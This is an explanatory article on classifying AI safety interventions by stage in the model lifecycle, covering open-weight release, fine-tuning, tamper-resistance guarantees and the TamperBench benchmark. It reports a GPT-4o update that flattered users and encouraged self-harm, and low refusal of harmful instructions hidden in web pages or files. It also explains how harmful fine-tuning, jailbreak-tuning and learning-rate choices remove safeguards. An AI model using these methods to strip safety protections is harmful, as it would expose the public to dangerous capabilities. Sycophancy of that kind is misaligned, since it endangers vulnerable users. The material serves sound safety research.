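# Classifying AI safety interventions by when they act in the model lifecycle

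## How a language model is built, released and modified

A safety intervention is any technical step meant to make an AI model less able or less disposed to cause harm, or to block harmful use of it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training text, train the finished model to decline certain requests, or put a filter between the model and its users. One common way to sort these methods is by lifecycle point, the stage of a model's life at which each one acts. This sorting matters most once a developer gives up control of a model, because other people can then train it further, and some safeguards withstand that training much better than others.

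There is no official list of stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists six, while RAND's security guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists four. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, defines a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. Its guidance, reprinted in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), allows for differences in how developers name and divide these steps. Most accounts of how a current model was developed still fit the outline below.

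| Lifecycle point | What changes | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The training text | The developer, with hired data workers |
| Pretraining | All the weights, starting from random values | The developer, sometimes on rented computers |
| Midtraining | The weights, on selected data | The developer |
| Post-training | The weights, on demonstrations and scored attempts | The developer, often with human raters |
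| Evaluation | Nothing directly, though results feed back into earlier stages | The developer and outside testers |
| Release | Who has access, and the software around the model | The developer |
| Use | Prompts, tools and filters | The provider of a hosted model, or whoever runs a downloaded one |
| Later modification | The weights again, or the software | The developer, a customer, or anyone who holds the weights |

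### Weights and gradient updates

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers. Engineers call them weights or parameters, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between the small processing units that make up the network. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the numbers start out random. The training program then feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The program compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next. For each weight it works out whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller, and by how much. This set of slopes is the gradient. Finally the program moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

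new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. One such step is called a gradient update, though real training programs refine the rule. All the later kinds of training repeat gradient updates with different data and a different measure of error.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found knowledge hard to remove once a model has learned it. The knowledge is not stored in a labelled part of the weights that an engineer could find and delete.

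### From raw text to a finished assistant

Most companies say little about how they train their models. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. It described a family of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and published the training data, the code and 380 snapshots taken during training. The largest model has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them to process each token.

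The team began by choosing the model's training text: web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of this text were synthetic, meaning that software generated them. The team settled the mixture in advance with small experiments to avoid repeating pretraining, which uses most of the computing power. The same concern applies to filtering data for safety. Casper and colleagues point out that a filtering mistake may show only at the end of a long run, and that fixing it may require training again from scratch.

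Pretraining is the first and longest training stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. During this stage, the K2-Horizon flagship processed 15.1 trillion tokens and acquired most of its knowledge and general command of language. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Midtraining came next and used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during this stage. The team also increased the amount of text the model can handle at once, from 8,000 tokens in pretraining to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training,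 usually longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant or agent. The K2 Team made five copies of the flagship, gave each a specialty, such as web search or scientific reasoning, and then trained each copy with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the outcome, and the updates make successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations.

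In the team's tests, post-training changed how the flagship model handled a stalled computer terminal. At the end of midtraining, the model handled this badly. It often sent the same interrupt commands again and again, and fewer than 5% of its repeated commands were simple waits, in which it sends a blank keystroke. Reinforcement learning raised that share to about half. The team then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations in which the agent waited in 70% of such moments, and in the released model nearly all repeated commands are waits. The model could almost certainly send a blank keystroke before post-training, so this stage changed a habit rather than adding a skill.

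The stages after pretraining take far less time than pretraining itself. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* how long each stage took for a model with 32 billion weights, trained on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining took about 44 days, midtraining took a day and a half, and an extra stage for long documents took one day. Post-training then took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

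Developers evaluate a model throughout this process and usually test it for safety before release. The K2 Team gave each of its models 16,458 test prompts in a chat setting and had another language model grade the answers. It also gave its flagship model 311 tasks to carry out as an agent, using tools inside sealed-off computers. For the chat tests, the team assumed an attacker who has no special access and can only write prompts. It warned that the scores are probably optimistic because nobody adapted the prompts to the model's answers. Someone who downloads the weights has more options than the attacker assumed in these tests.

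### Release, and the difference that open weights make

Releasing a model changes who has access to it. The K2 Team put its weights online under a permissive licence, along with compressed copies that store many of the weights at lower precision. The smallest copy of the flagship model takes up less than a third of the original's space and scored 0.74 points lower on average across three standard tests.

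Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an interface. The customer's program sends a prompt and gets a reply. Often the customer is using a system that contains a model, rather than the model alone. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but the provider can swap the model or tighten a filter at any time, and every user gets the change.

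An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Developers who don't release the weights can keep the model secret or give limited access through an app, a programming interface, or an interface that lets customers fine-tune the model. A fully open release, such as K2-Horizon or Olmo 3, includes the data and code as well as the weights. Both teams also published snapshots from earlier stages, so anyone can download either model as it was before post-training, without any restraint that post-training added.

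Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it, small language communities adapt it, and users with sensitive data keep that data on their own machines. But the developer loses most of the usual means of control, as Casper and colleagues explain. A developer can supply a filter with the weights, but users don't have to run it. Nobody sees the prompts centrally, so nobody can close the account of a user who is planning a crime.

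The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. A website that hosts a model can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded remain.

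Closed models can also be altered. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface, and researchers have shown that this can make its safeguards fail. But the company runs the training itself, can inspect the customer's data and can withdraw the resulting model. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

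### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. A company might fine-tune a model to draft contracts or write up medical notes. Researchers call fine-tuning benign if the person doing it intends no harm, and adversarial if the aim is to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that both kinds can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe when its developer released it. They also report that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are in circulation. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form of tampering. Tampering covers any change to a model's weights or activations, but not the writing of clever prompts. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a prompt.

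Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way round this. The weights of a network sit in large tables, or matrices. With LoRA the trainer leaves an original matrix W₀ untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product (times a fixed scaling factor, left out here) acts as a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and d columns, it holds d² numbers. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so together they hold 2dr numbers, as *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) sets out. The trainer chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. The K2 Team used a rank of 128 for adapters that make its 7-billion-weight model generate text faster. That model's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, so the trainer adjusts about 1 million numbers for a square matrix of that width,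 instead of 16.8 million. Training the adapters took 7 billion tokens, roughly a three-thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

B starts at zero, so an adapter changes nothing until training begins. Because the original weights stay intact, a user can switch between adapters for different tasks, which *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) lists as an advantage of the method. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that adapters often do worse than full fine-tuning but tend to preserve more of the model's existing knowledge. The main consequence for safety is that altering a model takes far fewer resources than building one.

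### The methods that recur, and what they aim at

Several interventions recur in the research on these stages. Data filtering removes documents or tokens on a dangerous subject before the model trains on them. Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning trains a finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or skill, for example in a risky branch of biology. Circuit breaking, another post-training method, redirects the model's internal activations on harmful material so that the model cannot process it normally. External classifiers are separate programs that check prompts or replies and block the dangerous ones. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and watches for problems before going further.

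Some of these methods target a model's capability, which is what it is able to do, and others target its propensity, which is what it tends to do. The K2 Team's agent tests measured both. The flagship model completed 86% of 57 legitimate tasks, which mainly reflects capability, and fully refused 47% of 254 harmful tasks in the same kinds of environment, which reflects propensity. The refusal rate depended heavily on how the harmful request arrived, even though the model's weights and skills were the same throughout. The model refused 84% of the time when a user asked outright for help with something malicious, in a group of tasks where the wording made the harm plain. The rate was 30% for malicious operations on files. When the harmful instruction was hidden in a web page, a file or a tool's output that the model read during an innocent task, it fully refused in one case out of 40.

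A refusal is poor evidence that a model is unable to fulfil a request. The model may already have the necessary knowledge and skills, in which case someone fine-tuning it only has to change its tendency to refuse. If the model never learned the subject, that person has to train it on the subject.

Safety interventions can be sorted in four ways: by when they act in the model lifecycle, by mechanism (what they change in the model or around it), by what they require (such as access to the training data or control of the servers), and by the threat they address (such as a careless customer or a determined attacker who holds the weights). For each scheme, developers about to publish a model can ask whether they can use its categories to predict which protections will survive after release. The answer depends partly on how much tampering a protection must withstand to count as surviving.

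## What it means for a safeguard to survive deployment

A deployment guarantee is a claim that a stated safety property holds after release, against a stated set of changes and up to a stated level of effort. Similarly, a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers this rating as an example for developers who claim that their safeguards are durable.

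A usable guarantee has four parts. The first is a property that a tester can measure, such as a score near random guessing on questions about dangerous biology. The second is the set of changes the tester may make to the model. The third is a budget that limits the tester's effort, whether in training updates, examples, money or number of attempts. The fourth is a requirement that the model stay useful, which applies to both developers and attackers. The safeguard has to leave the model's ordinary abilities roughly intact, because a developer could otherwise make a model safe by ruining it. An attacker who removes the refusals but ruins the model also gains little, so a tester can set a limit on lost capability and ignore attacks that exceed it.

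If a developer leaves out any of these parts, two people can test the same model, get opposite results and both be right.

### Changes in order of strength

| Change | What the person can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Write any input | For a hosted model, everything else |
| Benign fine-tuning | Train on harmless data for an ordinary purpose | For a hosted model, the training and the result; for an open-weight model, nothing |
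| Adversarial fine-tuning through a provider's service | Choose training data that will weaken a safeguard | The training program, checks on the data, access to the result |
| Full access to weights | Train by any method, edit weights or activations, change the software | Nothing |

The K2 Team's chat tests assumed an attacker who could only prompt the model. Benign fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which prompting does not, and can weaken a safeguard by accident. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call protection against such accidents the "safety regime" and protection against motivated attackers the "security regime".

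Even among safeguards that developers add during post-training, some survive benign fine-tuning much better than others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) taught several models to avoid harmful answers, then trained them on 400 harmless conversations. On StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher scores mean more useful answers to harmful requests, one model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12.

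Whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning also depends on the data and the training method. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to suppress refusals, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. In one set-up, about one training example in a thousand was a refusal, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. In another, with reinforcement learning and a different dataset, it lost 2%. A promise that a safeguard "withstands benign fine-tuning" is therefore too vague to test unless it names the data and the method. The team advises developers to check the behaviour again after any further training.

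A provider that screens customers' fine-tuning data has to miss very few harmful examples, because even a small number can leave a model vulnerable to attack. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after LoRA fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, attacks on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of three benchmarks.

Someone who holds the weights faces no screening and can pick any training method, delete parts of the network, or adjust its activations while it runs.

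The table ranks people by what they can do, not by the resources they need to do it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its internal representations without any training, using far fewer resources. A safeguard could withstand a thousand training updates and still fail against one of these methods.

### Recovery time and certificates

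When the allowed change is fine-tuning, the natural unit for the budget is the gradient update. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time (they call it "hitting time") as the first update at which the expected loss on the attack data falls to a threshold:

recovery time = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

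Here θₜ stands for the model's weights after t updates, and L is the loss, or average error, on the attacker's training examples. A low loss means the model has learned to give the answers the attacker wants. The tester considers the behaviour recovered when the loss falls to the threshold ε. E is an average over the random choices in the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

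The definition applies to one fully specified attack, including which weights the attacker trains, the update rule and the learning rate. Suppose a developer has suppressed a dangerous skill, and a tester sets the threshold at a loss of 1.0. The tester tries two attacks that differ only in learning rate. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Updates | Loss under the slow attack | Loss under the fast attack |
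|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 640 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the tester runs only the slow attack, the safeguard passes at 100 updates and fails at 1,000. Its recovery time is 640 updates, assuming the loss first reaches 1.0 then. The fast attack needs only 80 updates, so a guarantee that covers both attacks fails at 100 updates too. A third attack that reached the threshold in 30 updates but halved the model's score on a general exam wouldn't count if the guarantee allowed only a 10% loss of capability.

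A certificate is a proven lower bound on recovery time, derived from a property of the released model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish an attack-relative certificate, which covers a single attack, from a robust one, which must hold for every attack in a stated family and so can be no higher than the recovery time of the fastest. In the invented example, a bound of 600 updates would hold for the slow attack but not for the pair. Running a successful attack gives an upper bound instead. If the attack succeeds after 80 updates, the family's recovery time is at most 80, and a faster attack may still be found.

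Certificates are hard to get, and the main result of the same paper is that removing harmful information from a model cannot by itself supply one. The paper's count also starts only after the attacker has finished any preparation, so the amount of preparation needs a separate limit. The paper reports an experiment on a small model from which a skill had been removed. Rewriting the model's weights without changing its outputs reduced the number of updates needed to recover the skill from 280 to 25.

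Real safeguards can be just as sensitive to the learning rate as the invented one. In their earlier paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues tested a model protected by Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), in which developers simulate fine-tuning attacks while training the safeguard. They counted the model as recovered when it correctly answered more than 60% of a set of hazardous biology questions. At a learning rate of one millionth, the model still scored 31% after 510 updates, but at ten times that rate it recovered in about 66 updates.

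### Early conditions and early claims

Researchers had set out much of this framework by 2024, under the name of immunization. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) imagines an attacker with enough data but too small a budget to train a model from scratch, and lists four conditions for a good defence:

- **Resistance.** In the strong form, no amount of training pushes the model past a level of harmfulness that the defender has chosen. In the weak form, getting there takes more updates than the attacker can afford.
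- **Stability.** The immunized model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
- **Generalization.** The defence works against harmful examples that the defender never saw, from the same subject area or, more ambitiously, from a different one.
- **Trainability.** Other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the same number of updates.

Strong resistance means the recovery time is infinite, and weak resistance means it has a lower bound. Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. The paper includes it because many well-meaning users would want to break the defence if harmless training stopped working.

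One line of immunization research tries to slow harmful training by shaping the loss surface so that it curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The condition number measures this unevenness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports that a large condition number isn't enough, because the loss can still fall quickly wherever the harmful gradient is large.

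The 2024 paper also advised researchers to test their defences over a wide range of learning rates and to design attacks with the defence in mind. Qi and colleagues showed what can happen with narrower tests when they re-examined two defences that their developers had claimed were durable against fine-tuning.

One safeguard, RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. For another safeguard, TAR, Tamirisa et al. (2025) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers could not remove its protections even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues cite a claim of up to 5,000 steps from the paper's 2024 version.

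Qi and colleagues first repeated the RepNoise developers' own attack with the same model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code had no randomness, so every run gave the same result. The published figures fell within the range of outcomes from five shuffled runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. But when Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five different random seeds, each of the three attacks raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, to above 60% at least once.

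They then replaced the developers' custom training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Attacks on both defences generally became more reliable. The team also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few updates produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. An attacker could avoid this by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowering it later. TAR seems to have depended on the attacker's training being unstable.

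Some safeguards failed after fine-tuning on harmless data, or without any further training. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. An early TAR model scored near 25% on the biology test in the standard format, but above 45% when the testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this weakness but was overcautious with harmless biology questions.

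Part of the problem was how the developers summarised their results. The TAR paper tested 28 "adversaries" and reported the average as its main result. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. An average can be informative about careless users, but a determined attacker will use whichever attack works. Qi and colleagues still think such defences may hinder some attackers, and that modest claims about weaker threats are useful if developers specify those threats.

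### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for these claims. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with an added defence such as TAR or circuit breaking.

Each model was tested against nine tampering threats. Two were benign fine-tuning, one on all the weights and one with LoRA. Six were harmful fine-tuning: one on all the weights, one with LoRA, one in French, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", where the harmful examples also contain wording meant to get around refusals. The ninth left the weights unchanged and searched for numerical inputs that would make the model give harmful answers.

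For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of updates (from 16 to 1,024). The ninth attack took much more compute, so the team used one fixed configuration for it. The team discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, then kept the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score.

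Without the limit on lost capability, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning was one whose exam score had dropped from 59% to 18%. A model that impaired would be little help to a criminal.

Even with the limit in place, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One type of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the models, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective. Larger models don't seem to resist these attacks any better. In smaller searches of 30 trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

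The added defences achieved little. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 18% on the exam, while the undefended model scored about 45%. The team then applied seven defences itself to three different models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

A follow-up experiment provides a real case similar to the invented example. The team tuned Booster, a defence meant to reduce the effect of harmful training, against a weakened attack with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score after the full-strength attack was at least 0.82. A developer could honestly guarantee the tuned model against the weakened attack, which might be useful if the main worry is a customer being careless with data.

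TamperBench also gives early evidence that lifecycle stage may not reliably predict resistance. Among the Qwen3 models, post-trained models were generally harder to turn harmful than their base versions. For the 4-billion-weight model, the average score across the malicious attacks was 0.76 after post-training and 0.84 for the base version. In the Llama-3 family, the post-trained models were easier to turn harmful, clearly at 1 billion weights but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

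The reversal arises partly because StrongREJECT combines refusals with the quality of the answers. After tampering, the base and post-trained 8-billion-weight Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Post-training had probably made it better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. The post-trained 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, however, refused more often than its base version and gave weaker answers. A developer therefore can't predict from post-training alone whether it will make a model more or less resistant to tampering.

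A benchmark like this is well suited to disproving guarantees, because a single successful attack within the stated limits is enough. If a model did well, the tester still couldn't certify it as safe, because 40 trials had failed to find a good attack but another trial might find one. Even the high scores may understate the danger. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when the team increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, the scores of the best LoRA attacks rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

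The main scores also measure how harmful a model became but not how many updates that took, so they can't be used to determine recovery times. They come from one safety test, and *SafeTune* (2026) warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary. Hossain and colleagues did compare their test with three others and found moderate to fairly strong correlations, between 0.54 and 0.71. The largest gap is that their experiments cover attempts to make models refuse but leave out models that lack the dangerous knowledge because their developers filtered it from the training data.

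## Classifying by point in the lifecycle

People sorted safety measures by time long before there were language models. A scheme for road accidents and another for unfair decisions by software used time in different senses, and current schemes for AI models mix both senses.

### Two precedents

William Haddon, an American physician and public health official, divided road accidents into three phases in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (1970). The pre-crash phase covers what makes a crash more likely, such as drunk driving or a burst tyre. The crash phase covers what determines whether people are hurt in the crash and how badly. The post-crash phase covers what affects the outcome for survivors, such as ambulance care.

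Haddon thought that road safety work focused too narrowly on preventing crashes. He estimated that at least one car in five would eventually be in a crash that injured an occupant, so it made sense to design cars to protect people in a crash. Early research suggested that new steering assemblies, which absorbed energy instead of impaling the driver, reduced drivers' deaths and injuries by 70 to 80%.

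He later added a second dimension: the person, the vehicle or machine, and the surroundings. Planners can check the resulting table, the Haddon matrix, cell by cell for gaps. For a dangerous factory machine, his examples include a shield over the moving parts (before an accident), an automatic shut-off if a worker gets caught (during it), and a release that frees a trapped hand (afterwards). Researchers still use the matrix; *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* (2025), for example, uses it to plan how to prevent childhood injuries.

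The matrix doesn't show which measures work best. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon warned that it was an aid to thinking and not "a formula or guide for action in specific cases". He gave the example of polio, where closing swimming pools acts earlier in the chain of causes than vaccination, but vaccination is more effective and doesn't require children to keep changing their behaviour. He separated "active" measures, which need people to keep doing something, from "passive" ones, which don't. He wrote that passive measures had done much better in the experience of public health agencies.

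The fairness scheme deals with software that helps make decisions such as who gets a loan or a job offer. In *Conscientious Classification* (2017), d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta linked the causes of discrimination to the stages of building a model, so that data scientists could anticipate problems. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the learning procedure, and post-processing changes the model's predictions. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which presents a toolkit of nine such methods, defines the categories by what the user has access to. Someone who can edit the training data can use pre-processing, while someone who has only a finished model and can't look inside it is limited to post-processing.

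Tests of the toolkit suggest that a method's category does not reliably predict its results. On US census data, one post-processing method, which changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, made predictions considerably fairer but much less accurate. Two other post-processing methods did not significantly change fairness or accuracy. The categories also overlap, and *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) counts adversarial training as both in-processing and post-processing. The division is still standard, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a practical reason for choosing post-processing, which is that it does not require retraining the model.

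### Four current schemes

Casper and colleagues sort safeguards for open-weight models into five categories: curating the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies after release. They include only safeguards that raise distinct questions for open-weight models. This rules out ordinary refusal training and output filters, which users can switch off.

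Research on harmful fine-tuning usually assumes a different situation, in which a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's data and hosts the result. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that the customer chooses the data and the company controls everything else. Alignment-stage defences prepare the model before the customer's data arrives. Fine-tuning-stage defences change how the company trains on that data, for instance by mixing in examples of safe answers. Post-fine-tuning defences try to repair the model. The updated survey adds a pretraining stage and lists data filtering as the only defence there. *Surgery* (2026) also sorts defences into four types by stage.

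Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, give fine-tuning its own lifecycle and sort attacks and defences into pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning phases. The post-tuning phase includes what happens when people share adapters or merge them into other models. They record separately whether a model has already had safety training, because a method from any phase may work differently on a base model than on an assistant.

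The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety brought together more than 45 specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. They had in mind application developers, who usually start from a model someone else has trained. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) contains tables with a row for each kind of harm and a column for each part of the work after pretraining. Like Haddon's matrix, the tables help readers find gaps. For example, the participants found no open benchmark for testing a model specifically on child safety.

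| Scheme | Stages | Intended setting | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Data curation, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring after deployment | Release of open-weight models | Output filters, ordinary refusal training |
| Huang and colleagues | Pretraining, alignment, fine-tuning, post-fine-tuning | Fine-tuning as a paid service | Defences against anything but harmful fine-tuning |
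| Li and colleagues | Pre-tuning, during-tuning, post-tuning | Fine-tuning by a service or by users themselves | Attacks through prompts alone, large-scale poisoning of pretraining data |
| François and colleagues | Data for tuning and evaluation, model tuning, filtering, evaluation, monitoring | Applications built on open models | Alignment methods, most pretraining work |

François and colleagues left out alignment methods, such as refusal training, because most of them serve purposes besides safety. But their "model tuning" column includes TAR, a tamper-resistance method that Huang and colleagues classify as an alignment-stage defence.

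The schemes differ more seriously on a method called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. Developers often begin every conversation with a safety prompt, a standing instruction to behave safely. With this method, they leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and restore it when people use the model. Huang and colleagues put the method in the fine-tuning stage. Li and colleagues put it in the pre-tuning phase, alongside methods that add safety examples to the training data. Yet the safety prompt takes effect only during use, after both stages.

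Latent adversarial training has a similar problem. In this method, developers disturb a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. Huang and colleagues and *Antibody* (2026) class it as a post-fine-tuning defence, while Hossain and colleagues class it as an alignment-stage defence.

### Three meanings of "when"

Part of the confusion is that "when does this safeguard act?" can be a question about any of these:

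- **Time of application:** when does someone do the work?
- **Time of effect:** when does the protection make a difference?
- **End of control:** how long must the developer keep control of the model, or of the software around it, for the protection to hold?

Haddon sorted safety measures by when they take effect. A factory installs seat belts and fuel tanks before any accident, but he listed belts under the crash phase and fuel-tank standards under the post-crash phase, because those standards prevent fires after a collision. His distinction between active and passive measures comes closer to sorting by when control ends, since it depends on whether someone has to keep cooperating.

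Schemes for classifying AI safety interventions mostly sort them by when they are applied, though not consistently. For example, Casper and colleagues discuss model watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, under monitoring after deployment, which is when a watermark becomes useful. But a watermark that is hard to remove has to be built into the weights, so the developer must add it before release.

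The three questions give different answers for three common safeguards.

| Safeguard | Time of application | Time of effect | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining, and before any later training on new data | During training, when the model doesn't learn the subject, and then whenever someone needs that knowledge | Release, if users can only write prompts; against fine-tuning, it depends on how much training the attacker can afford |
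| Refusal training | Post-training | When a harmful request arrives | Release, if users can only write prompts; often never, if they can fine-tune the model |
| Output classifier | Any time before use | When the model produces a reply | Never: someone has to run the classifier on every reply |

**Data filtering** happens early in the lifecycle, but filtering only the pretraining text isn't enough, because the model can still learn a removed subject if the midtraining data includes it. Users can't switch off this protection after release, because it consists of knowledge the model lacks. They can, however, supply that knowledge in a prompt. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included the relevant text. To prevent that, a developer would need some control over what reaches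 the model during use.

**Refusal training** is also part of the weights, so it stays with every downloaded copy. Someone who can only write prompts may get around the refusals but can't remove them. Someone who can fine-tune the model can remove them, and Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have repeatedly undone this kind of training within dozens of updates. The point at which the developer loses control therefore depends on which changes its guarantee covers. Refusal training might support a modest guarantee about a hosted chatbot but no useful guarantee about downloadable weights.

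**An output classifier** has no fixed place in the model's training, since a company can build one before, during or after it, or buy one from another company. Sorting by time of effect would group classifiers with refusals, because both act at about the same moment. But a refusal comes from the weights, while a classifier protects people only if the system's operator keeps running it, which a developer can ensure only for a hosted model.

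A method can also depend on the developer's control for much longer than its label suggests. Li and colleagues describe BackdoorAlign, a defence for companies that fine-tune models for customers. The company adds a few examples of safe answers to the customer's data, each starting with the same secret string of 150 random tokens. As few as 11 examples can be enough for the model to associate the string with safe behaviour. The company then adds the string to every user prompt. Li and colleagues list this under pre-tuning, but they note that it works only while the company controls both the training and later use. If a developer took "pre-tuning" to mean "finished before release" and published the model, the protection would stop working as soon as users ran it without the string.

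### What the stage predicts well

The lifecycle point is a good guide to who can apply a method. Only the original developer can filter the pretraining data, unless someone else is willing to train a model from scratch. A company that builds on an open-weight model can still fine-tune it, test it and add filters. A company that uses someone else's hosted model may be able to change only the prompts and the surrounding software. *AI Fairness 360* used the same reasoning about access for biased classifiers.

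The point at which a method acts also roughly predicts how much work it takes to redo, which can be very different from the work it took the first time. Casper and colleagues mention a data-filtering process that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but correcting a mistake in the filter may mean training the model again. A faulty classifier is much easier to fix, because the provider can replace it without retraining the model.

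Between these extremes, the total work depends on how often it has to be repeated. Vaccine, an alignment-stage defence, trains the model to withstand small disturbances to its activations. As Li and colleagues point out, the provider does this extra work once, however many customers later fine-tune the model. Repeating the full safety training after each customer's job would take far more work. Huang and colleagues say providers don't usually do this, partly because of the extra work and partly because the new training might damage the skill the customer wanted.

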